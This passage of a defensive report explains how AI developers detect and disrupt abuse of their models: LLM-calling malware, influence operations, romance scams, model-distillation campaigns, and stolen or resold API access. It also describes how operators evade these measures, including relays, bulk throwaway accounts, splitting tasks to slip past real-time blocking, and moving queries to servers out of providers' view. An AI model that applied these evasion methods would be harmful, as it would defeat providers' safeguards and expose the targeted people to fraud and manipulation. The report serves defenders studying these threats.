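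API keys rank fairly low in the adapted Pyramid of Pain because attackers can easily get new ones. But malware already on victims' devices can't use a new key unless the attacker has a way to deliver it. Otherwise, the attacker has to infect the same people again with a new version. Revoking a key can therefore seriously disrupt an attacker with many infected devices but barely affect one who is about to start a new campaign.

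The damage also depends on how much of the malware needs the model. The table below shows what Google's and ESET's descriptions imply for each family, assuming nobody has already copied the generated code into the malware.

| Family | What revocation should stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its code | Copying itself to shared drives |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Generating collection commands, once none of its tokens work | Attackers' use of documents already stolen |
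| HONESTCUE | Downloading more malware | Any malware it has already started |
| PROMPTSPY | Automated tapping, until it receives a new key | The attackers' remote control of the phone |
| QUIETVAULT | The AI search, if the victim's own access ends | Theft of login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services for programmers |
| PromptLock | Nothing, if the model runs on private hardware | Everything |

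PROMPTSTEAL shows why the number of keys matters. If the malware can switch to another token when one fails, revoking 99% of its 270 tokens still leaves two or three working. The tokens were in the malware, so anyone who took it apart could send Hugging Face the list. Google thinks the attackers probably stole them. If so, revoking them would also interrupt the real owners' work, though the owners would presumably accept that to keep Russian military intelligence from using their tokens.

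PROMPTSPY's developers planned for this response. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators could replace its Gemini keys remotely, through the same channel they use to control infected phones. Google can still revoke each key it finds, but defenders would have to block that channel or remove the app to stop the malware permanently. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and says Android's built-in protection blocks the known versions. It hasn't said how many phones this affected, if any.

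QUIETVAULT uses the AI tools on a programmer's computer, so the provider has no attacker's key to revoke. The malware's requests arrive mixed in with the programmer's normal work, presumably under the programmer's account. Closing that account would punish the victim and would not protect other victims, who each have their own accounts. A provider could instead search for QUIETVAULT's prompt across accounts and warn the owners of any accounts where it appears.

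PromptLock does not use a commercial provider. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* reports that ESET discovered it in August 2025 and that it turned out to be academic work. According to the security company SonicWall, it sends fixed prompts to gpt-oss:20b through software compatible with Ollama, a program for running models on private hardware. OpenAI made the model, but it has no record of the requests and no key it could revoke to stop them. The model has about 20 billion parameters, far too many to hide inside a small malicious file, so an attacker would need a suitable computer to run it on. If the attacker used a single server, defenders could block its address as they would any other server that controls malware.

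Providers can also block the prompt instead of the key. After studying PROMPTFLUX, Google strengthened its classifiers and Gemini itself so that the model could refuse this kind of request. A refusal affects every copy of the malware, whichever key it uses, so an attacker could not get around it by replacing the key. This approach suits PROMPTFLUX because its prompts openly ask for help avoiding antivirus software. For HONESTCUE, Google would have to match the particular prompt closely, and the malware's developer could reword it in the next version.

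Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* predicts that malware authors will move the model requests to their own control servers. An infected device would send its data to the attacker's server, which would query the model and return the commands. The malware would then contain neither the key nor the prompt, so the searches that found MalTerminal would fail. The provider would also see requests from one customer's server instead of from hundreds of victims' devices. It could still revoke that customer's key, but the attacker could replace the key on the server without updating the infected devices.

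## Detecting influence operations and scams

In an influence operation, people try to sway public debate while hiding who is behind the effort. Most of the text in these operations, and in many scams, would be harmless if an ordinary user had written it. A comment about electricity prices or a friendly message to a stranger breaks no rule. Investigators therefore look at how many people one user is pretending to be, who the intended readers are, and who is supervising the work.

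In GTG-54004, a case in Kenya from Anthropic's September 2026 report, one user had Claude produce political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous remarks from ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs, and a real supporter could have written any of them. They were deceptive because one person was posing as fifty, which nobody could tell from a single tweet. The user ran the same workflow for retail brands, turning a promotional announcement into supposedly organic tweets with a link in every fifth one.

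People targeted by scams also paste the messages into chatbots to check whether they are genuine. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. If a classifier flagged typical scam wording wherever it appeared, up to three quarters of the flagged conversations might come from the targets.

Sometimes the conversation contains no sign of the deception. GTG-15001, the dating-app business that used throwaway accounts, had more than 4,700 AI personas talk to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Its instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app. Anthropic found that nothing in the conversations showed that the company advertised its matches as human and charged people to talk to them.

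### Signs in what users do

The examples below come from OpenAI's reports of October 2025 and February 2026. The last column is there because each of these habits can also be innocent.

| What the user does | Example | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes batches of comments in different voices | "Fish Food" produced seven tweets from one prompt for different accounts to post | Advertising agencies |
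| Writes every part of a conversation | Scammers translated a whole investment chat from Chinese in one block, including the "expert" and the hesitant investors | Scriptwriters |
| Invents people | "Nine—emdash Line", a likely Chinese operation, asked for lists of common Tibetan names | Novelists |
| Translates for one fixed audience | Russian-speaking users in "Trolling Stone" had articles put into Argentinian Spanish | Exporters |
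| Passes on orders or reports to a superior | A user in "Trolling Stone" pasted in a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account | Any marketing team |
| Follows a script from first contact to payment | "Date Bait" handed each target from a "receptionist" to a "mentor" | Sales staff |

Several of these habits together are harder to explain innocently than any one alone. The operation called Trolling Stone concerned Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Some users produced articles defending him, and others wrote comments while posing as readers of those articles. An exporter also needs Argentinian Spanish, but it has no reason to invent Argentinian readers who agree with its articles.

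Orders and reports are especially useful because they can reveal the purpose of the work. In "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia wrote about African politics and pasted in Russian-language feedback from a manager. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonize Donald Trump's team. Without that statement, an investigator might have taken the article for a sincere opinion.

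### Matching conversations to public posts

A social media company usually finds an operation after it has started posting. An AI developer may see the drafts first, but cannot track them once the user copies them elsewhere. To find where the text appeared, investigators can search public websites for passages that the model wrote. A match identifies the account that posted it, and the account's creation date, location and other posts may provide further leads.

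OpenAI matched ChatGPT outputs to posts on X when it investigated Fish Food, a set of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. None of the accounts that posted the operation's comments declared a connection to Rybar. A single prompt had produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. One stranger might happen to write the same short tweet as a model, but six accounts are very unlikely to match six tweets from the same batch by coincidence.

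Copies aren't always exact. One Trolling Stone article appeared online almost word for word, but without the long dashes that many readers associate with AI. Somebody had also removed the dashes from a No Bell article on a Ghanaian news site, leaving a garbled sentence. Investigators therefore have to allow for small edits, which leads to more accidental matches.

Timing matters too, because users also paste in text that is already public. If the model produced a comment before it appeared online, somebody must have copied it from the conversation to the website. In the Trolling Stone operation, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025, and several news sites published it the next day under a Spanish-sounding name. Other members of the operation then cited the article in Facebook comments as proof that *Rolling Stone*'s Argentinian edition had been wrong about Rudnev.

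Public records can support a match. The operation's articles also appeared on Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, but Facebook listed their administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. No Bell's articles often carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators did not find him in Norway's national research database or the university's library catalog. A photograph of him matched the profile picture of a law student in St Petersburg.

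A match shows that text moved from one place to another, but not who moved it. OpenAI could not determine how Fish Food's comments reached the accounts that posted them. The user might have controlled those accounts, sold the text to their owners or sent it to someone who distributed it. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because platforms delete posts and many messages are private.

### The "cyber special operations" account

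Investigators can also use a conversation with their company's model to find posts that the model did not write. OpenAI did this after banning a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and against foreign opponents.

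In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, including through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents
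- using fake accounts and real internet users to stir up discontent over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing anger at US tariffs
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing for a while. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The campaign in the report included the first five parts of the plan, so the refusal had apparently not prevented the campaign. According to the report, the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

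OpenAI doesn't know which model, if any, the team used instead. In another report, the user claimed that teams in their province had tried locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

Investigators searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, many by accounts created around that time. The posts included cartoons about Takaichi's alleged far-right connections and about tariffs, which matched the status report. In November, a more idiomatic version of the Japanese hashtag appeared with the same cartoons. One YouTube channel published the same video under both versions, so the same operators had probably corrected their Japanese.

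An X account and a website connected this campaign to older ones. In November the account posted five tweets with the first hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine hostile replies in January to "Teacher Li", a Chinese dissident whom the user named as a target. The user also described a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. That exact phrase was on the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to the Chinese operation Spamouflage in 2024.

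These matches vary in strength. Hardly anyone was using the hashtag, so the user is unlikely to have learned of it from the news. The user's account of a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian matches a 2023 Voice of America report, which shows that the campaign happened, but the user could have read about it. Investigators found no public evidence for other claims, including one that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident. People also exaggerate in reports to their superiors, so a few confirmed claims don't make the rest reliable.

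The user described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, and more than 100 tactics, including filing thousands of false complaints to get dissidents' accounts restricted. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's figures, but it concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

### Date Bait, from advertisement to payment

OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). Date Bait, a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia, went through all three.

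For the ping, or first contact with targets, the scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for an invented dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They aimed the ads at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link opened a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to the messaging service Telegram with a promotional code.

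On Telegram, the zing combined automation with human workers who used ChatGPT. The conversation became more sexual, and the "receptionist" invited the man to join dating platforms called LoveCode and SexAction, where a feed showed AI-written messages congratulating fictitious customers on their prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and urged him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit.

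The scammers called the final payment the "kill". To get it, they invented fees, such as 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data error. (OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the time.) When a man had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and marked his case as closed.

Many of the requests could have come from a legitimate business. The scammers had ChatGPT write advertising, analyze accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. But they also asked for daily reports that listed each victim, the worker responsible and the estimated value of the "kill". Some users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI doesn't say which of these signs led it to the network.

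The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure because it couldn't see the bank transfers. Payment records would measure harm much better than the number of people who saw the ads.

### Stop News returns

"Stop News" was an influence operation from Russia that OpenAI first reported in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI announced that it had banned more accounts that were producing material for the same fake news outlets, which were aimed at Africa and Britain. The operators had kept the outlets' names, which made the continuation easy to recognize.

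But they had changed how they produced it. The earlier accounts had made unusually many images, while the new ones concentrated on text and video. A typical user pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a video script, then a French translation of the script, then a description and hashtags that would do well in searches. In the most elaborate cases, the user split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator.

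OpenAI matched these prompts to scenes in a TikTok video that praised Russia's Africa Corps. One caption contained a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. Somebody had probably transcribed the caption from the soundtrack without having a French speaker check it.

The accounts also wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites. This mix suggests that the accounts belonged to a marketing company that ran influence operations alongside its ordinary work.

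### Measuring reach

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an influence operation changed anyone's mind. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives the example of two opposing rallies in Houston that Russian trolls secretly organized in 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other. Without knowing what the trolls wanted, nobody can say whether they succeeded. Nimmo therefore proposed measuring how far a message spreads from the community where the operators first plant it.

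| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the original communities | Stop News |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food |
| 4 | Mainstream media | No Bell and Trolling Stone |
| 5 | Celebrities or political candidates | The Russian fake think tank that OpenAI reported in October 2026 |
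| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led to the party chair's resignation |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the scale, and Nimmo is a coauthor of OpenAI's October 2025 report. A category describes an operation at one moment, so an operation's category can rise or fall over time. A high category does not prove that an operation had influence. For example, a politician might repeat a false claim in a debate, and everyone else might reject it.

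The published engagement figures show how little a category reveals about the size of an audience.

| Operation | What investigators could count | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Typically a few hundred followers per Facebook page and under ten reactions per post | Low 4 |
| No Bell | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page and almost none on three others | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch; about 1.4 million subscribers to Rybar's main Telegram channel | High 3 |
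| Stop News | 172 followers on its main X account; about 255,000 YouTube views across 50 videos | 2 |
| Campaign against Takaichi | At most four views per YouTube video and 108 for a cartoon on Pixiv | Not given |

No Bell and Trolling Stone rank above Fish Food on the scale because they placed articles on African and Argentinian news sites, although Rybar had a far larger following. An operation ranks higher when it gets into a new kind of outlet, even if few people read the article there.

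The most-viewed of the six Fish Food tweets came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. That is a reasonable explanation for the gap in views, but because a model wrote all six tweets, they can't show whether human-written ones would have drawn more or fewer views.

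A rating can be wrong if the evidence for a breakout is misleading. OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category 3 because several British websites appeared to have partnered with it. Later research by VIGINUM, a French government agency, and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictitious. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the websites' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

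View counts can be fake as well. Anthropic linked GTG-84005, a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's operators used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could choose how many artificial views a post received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for a senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify those numbers and found no evidence that the operation had reached real communities, so it rated the operation Category 2.

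The scale works less well for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations between people and AI, and how far fake personas become part of a community. Such a framework is needed for cases like the operation Anthropic calls GTG-84006, whose operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real Iranian activist, imitate him and hold political conversations with his contacts. The operation rates only Category 2 on the scale, but a message from a trusted friend may influence someone more than thousands of tweets from strangers.

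### Large operations that few people read

Investigators can still draw firm conclusions about an operation's resources and intentions when it produces a lot but hardly anyone responds. The "cyber special operations" user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. If the figures are accurate, the unit had plenty of labor but attracted very little public attention.

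The reason so few people responded is less clear. The user wrote that within days platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi, so investigators saw only what was left. Anthropic banned the French agency behind GTG-54002's 70 fake news sites before it had built a real audience. The ban may have prevented one from forming, but the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles with little visible response. Many operations fail without an AI developer intervening, so a low view count is weak evidence that a ban worked.

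Operators don't necessarily stop when few people read their posts. OpenAI thought Trolling Stone was designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to achieve it. A contractor with a quota of 20 posts a day can meet it without persuading anyone, and a client who sees only the daily report may keep paying.

Harassment can work even if only its target sees it. The Chinese user's reports described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and three of the X accounts the user named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025. One of the three, belonging to the dissident Hui Bo, was restricted by then, and a search for his name returned a list of impostors.

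## What developers do once an operator is found

Banning accounts is the quickest way to stop an operator, but developers can also use what they have learned to find related accounts and try to identify who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, an average of fewer than four each, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July. It attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether one actor was behind all of it.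 Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts and tightened its controls on new ones. It also closed a pathway that could expose hidden reasoning, so an operator with 15,000 fresh accounts would need a different method. Independent researchers had tested related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. The same attacks no longer worked for them after the companies acknowledged their report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Outsiders can test such a repair but can't easily check whether a ban has kept an operator out.

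### What each response takes away

| Response | What the operator loses | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | The accounts that investigators have linked | Open, buy or steal others |
| Revoking a key | One credential | Use another key |
| Sharing hashes, addresses and domains | Traces left by earlier attacks | Replace them |
| Warning a victim | Access to that victim, if the victim acts in time | Attack somebody else |
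| Getting a software flaw repaired | A way into every updated system | Look for another flaw or an outdated system |
| Adding a classifier, probe or rule | A working method on the guarded model | Change the method or the model |
| Suing | Websites and possibly anonymity | Rebuild out of the court's reach |

The first three responses target things an attacker can replace. Even if investigators spent weeks finding a cluster by its behavior, banning only its accounts costs the operator little more than the price of new ones. Revoking a key can disrupt the operation more when the key is built into malware that has already infected people's devices.

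New detectors can create more work for the operator, depending on what they detect. A rule that matches a prompt's exact wording fails when the operator rewrites the prompt, but a classifier that detects attempts to steal data in bulk may still work after the operator changes the wording, account and network address.

### Watching before banning

Developers say little in public about when they delay a ban. They sometimes have good reason to delay one, because an operator who loses a few accounts learns that somebody is looking and may change whatever links the remaining accounts.

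Suppose an operator runs 100 accounts, investigators have found ten, and any account they miss stays active for 30 days after the ban. If they ban the ten immediately, the operator gets 2,700 account-days of use from the other 90. If they instead watch for five days, find 80 accounts and ban them together, the operator gets 500 account-days during the wait and 600 from the remaining 20 accounts, or 1,100 in total. But if they have found only 30 accounts after five days, the total is 2,600, barely less than if they had banned the first ten immediately. These hypothetical figures treat every day of use as equally harmful.

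That last assumption is wrong for many intrusions. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours would have finished long before a five-day watch ended. Waiting is easier to justify when an operation writes comments nobody reads, or when a company uses accounts to collect training data over several months.

Investigators can also ban accounts while they continue investigating, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Another compromise is to block the most dangerous requests and leave the account open, although repeated refusals may also alert the operator.

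### Warnings and shared evidence

A warning can help a victim even if the attacker has moved to another AI model. Criminals had learned to bypass the two-factor login of the server administration tool and were planning to exploit the flaw on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned the tool's maker, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. A patch protects everyone who installs it, including from attackers Google has never seen. But attackers can study a patch by comparing the software before and after it, as exploit_agent did, so the protection depends on how fast people update.

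Developers also pass evidence to other companies and to governments. OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia, shared indicators with industry partners and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. In what appears to be the same case, OpenAI blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A messaging service or bank can look up a scammer's phone number or payment account in its own records, which OpenAI can't search.

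A description of an operator's method is often more useful to another AI developer than a list of accounts. OpenAI's account names would not help Google, for instance, but the weakness that exposed hidden reasoning affected both companies. OpenAI shared its findings on that campaign through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. It also worked with outside providers whose services had carried some of the traffic.

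AI developers can report operators to authorities, who have powers that developers lack. In October 2026 OpenAI told authorities about a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark", which was behind a fake think tank. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported that the think tank had real employees, some of whom may not have known whom they were working for. Banning the ChatGPT accounts did nothing about the organization or its staff, but a government can question the staff and investigate who pays them.

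### From a case to a detector

Anthropic has given the most specific account of how it turned findings into detectors. After studying banned accounts, it expanded its classifiers and probes, and these were in use by June 2026, while its signals for autonomous agents were still in development. Guru and colleagues also reported that Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models to block prohibited requests in real time, such as requests for help developing ransomware or stealing large amounts of data.

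Few of the banned accounts used Claude to move between machines, the conduct that worries Anthropic most, so Anthropic has few real examples of it. A classifier trained only on those cases might recognize a few operators' habits and miss the next operator who does the same thing differently. Anthropic could generate artificial examples, as it did for its Constitutional Classifiers, but these would reflect what its staff expect attackers to do.

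Real-time blocking can stop a request before it causes harm, whereas a ban usually follows an investigation. Blocking also works when the request comes from a stolen key or a new account, because it is based on the request itself. An operator may still get around it by splitting up the task or switching to a less protected model, including one of Anthropic's older ones.

Blocking also affects people who defend networks, because their requests look like attacks. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to let them continue their work. An attacker who previously needed only a plausible story would have to get approval or take over an approved account. Guru and colleagues don't say what applicants have to prove or how many have been turned away. A strict process could exclude students and independent researchers. An approved organization's key would also be worth more to a thief than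 an ordinary one.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic also studies its most capable model's offensive skills before making the model widely available. This lets the company prepare safeguards for attacks that haven't happened yet, without having to catch someone first.

Google describes a similar process in more general terms. It uses what it learns from investigations to update its classifiers and the models themselves. Engineers can respond to a new case faster by adding or adjusting a classifier, since this doesn't require changing the model. Changing the model to refuse a kind of request takes longer, but the change then applies wherever the model is deployed. Google also recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure of services that pool many AI accounts behind one address. Detecting such a service can expose many operators at once, but the service can move to new servers.

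OpenAI says less about building new detectors and more about sharing what it finds. In October 2025 it described its routine as banning accounts and, where appropriate, sharing insights with partners. Its response to the July 2026 campaign shows that it also rebuilds its defenses after a case. None of the three companies has published figures on how much these changes reduce the abuse that gets through, so it isn't possible to say whose approach works best.

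### Storm-2139

Microsoft tried to deter misuse by suing the people behind it. The case began in July 2024, when somebody used a customer's stolen API key to make sexualized images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the key, but its staff soon saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. Customers had left those keys exposed on a public platform.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. This is a form of LLMjacking, the use or resale of access that belongs to someone else. Banning an account would mainly have hurt the customer whose key the group had stolen. The group could probably also have moved to another company's service. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reported evidence that it had targeted services from OpenAI, Anthropic,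 Amazon and Google.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would also help the company gather evidence about the people involved and how they made money.

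A lawsuit can reach an operation whose members live abroad through the operation's ties to the place where the court sits. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that the defendants used .org and .net web addresses, which are managed by organizations based in Reston, Virginia, and copied their images to a computer in the state. Its claims include computer fraud, racketeering, trademark violations and circumvention of copyright protections. The complaint also covers three users who gained access unlawfully but don't appear to have made prohibited images, so a classifier that looked only at images would have had no reason to flag them.

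When the case became public in January 2025, people in the group's channels began speculating about who the defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others sent the lawyers tips blaming fellow members, which helped investigators identify defendants. In February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four people as the main developers of the tools:

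- Arian Yadegarnia, of Iran
- Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong
- Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam

These are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, but kept the right to refile them. Microsoft helped the affected customers improve their security, told known victims about the images and strengthened its filters.

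The quarrels suggest that members feared being identified, a fear that a ban had not caused. Microsoft considers the group's reaction proof that legal action deters criminals, but the quarrels don't show that fewer people now steal keys or make such images. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the unit's cases up to June 2026, mentions no arrests or judgment against Storm-2139. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two cases about phishing services.

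An earlier case provides better evidence that seizing a supplier's infrastructure can reduce abuse. Storm-1152, a business based in Vietnam, had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale to other criminals. Microsoft says that its legal action and improved detection cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. The figure doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, but it concerns the supply of accounts, which makes individual bans so easy to escape.

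Lawsuits are slow, however. Microsoft filed its complaint about five months after the first key was stolen, and took another two months to name anyone. A lawsuit may still be worth the wait when revocation has already failed. In a 2026 case about fraudulently obtained software certificates, a New York court noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of them without stopping the group, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime*.

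### What to publish

Public reports reach people a developer wouldn't know to warn. The Iranian operation that OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. An editor who reads about the case has reason to check the next unfamiliar contributor. Anthropic's public account of one influence operation also gave OpenAI the details it needed to recognize an actor it had already banned.

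Attackers can read the same reports and learn which habits exposed them. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that some persistent threat actors appeared to have changed their behavior to remove telltale signs. Published reports may have contributed, but the actors could also have learned from other sources. For example, operators who removed long dashes from their articles could have learned from any reader that people associate long dashes with AI.

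Developers can limit what they give away by fixing a weakness before they describe it. OpenAI published its account of the hidden-reasoning campaign two months after stopping it. Microsoft kept harmful prompts and images out of its court filings, and it addressed the methods users had used to get around its filters before it described those methods.

The risk also depends on how easily the attacker can act on the information. Once a company publishes a malicious domain, the operator can abandon it the same day, though defenders can still search their old records for it. An operator hired to attack specific targets can do much less with the knowledge that investigators found its cluster through those targets. The most sensitive detail is usually the exact signal that led to the detection. OpenAI's account of ScopeCreep and Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 both leave it out.

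## How malicious users changed their methods

Most of the changes developers have reported affect how malicious users get access to a model and whose name they use. Sometimes these users want to save money rather than avoid detection, because the best models are expensive. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that Google considers the cost of access one of the main barriers for threat actors. Stealing access makes a group harder to identify even if it only wanted to save money.

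### Replacing banned accounts in bulk

The ScopeCreep developer used a new account for each conversation, but a program can open accounts in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, a group linked to China, had tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts with AI services and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly also gets past the puzzles and text-message codes meant to stop automated sign-ups. Google doesn't say whether it worked for UNC6201.

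New accounts weaken any signal that depends on an account's history. If an account is a day old, investigators have no requests from last month to compare with this week's. A burst of sign-ups followed by cancellations may stand out, although many honest customers also cancel a trial on the first day to avoid a later charge. The work done through the accounts is a better signal, because investigators can link ten accounts that continue the same project one after another, however new they are.

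The cost to the operator depends on how long each account lasts. If a replacement costs *a* dollars and survives for *T* days, keeping *n* accounts running costs

*n* × *a* / *T*

dollars a day. Suppose a replacement costs $5. A spy with one account that lasts 30 days pays about 17 cents a day, which rises to $5 if the provider learns to ban each account after a day. For a company copying a model through 1,000 accounts, the same improvement raises the cost from about $167 a day to $5,000. Faster bans therefore hurt operations that need volume much more than they hurt a spy.

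The average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Bans may have made accounts scarcer, but growing demand could explain the increase just as well, since the numbers of buyers and sellers also rose sharply. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), Google's Jamie Collier said that criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but will pay for a company's, so the average may also have risen because sellers offered a larger share of company accounts.

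### Routing through relays and resellers

A relay collects requests from one or more users and sends them through a pool of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC5673, a China-linked group that mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used public software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google also lists public control panels that track usage limits across many accounts, and browsers that disguise the device used for each account. An operator can build a relay from such tools with little original programming.

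Relays make it harder to connect an account with a person. A relay may spread one operator's requests across fifty accounts and mix requests from fifty people in a single account, so a summary of that account would not describe any one person. But the requests still contain the operator's code and targets, so a monitor that compares requests across accounts, like the one Brown and colleagues tested, can group the related ones.

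Providers can also look for relays' servers in their network data, as Google suggests, and examine the accounts that connect through them. But legitimate companies use similar software to manage requests to several models, so finding a relay justifies investigating the accounts behind it, not banning them all. Relay operators can move to new servers, but they have to do so without losing their customers.

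Users who don't want to run a relay can pay a reseller. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described attackers selling stolen access to people whom AI providers had banned and to customers in sanctioned countries. Google now calls some resellers "LLM Mixers". These resellers pool stolen keys, meter each customer's use and hide where requests come from, according to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*.

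One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A banned user who switches to Jet Night could pay less than before the ban. But the service is less reliable, and has announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

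Buyers also have to trust the reseller. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic found that the group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, malware stayed on the victim's device and collected each new login, so resetting a stolen key didn't stop the theft. A criminal who buys access risks being cheated in the same ways, and even a reseller who delivers the right model may be able to read the buyer's prompts.

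### Working under stolen keys

Anthropic explains that a stolen API key is useful to an attacker in three ways. The attacker can sell it on established markets for keys, or use it to run requests at the owner's expense. The key also hides the attacker's identity, because the provider's records show the owner's name.

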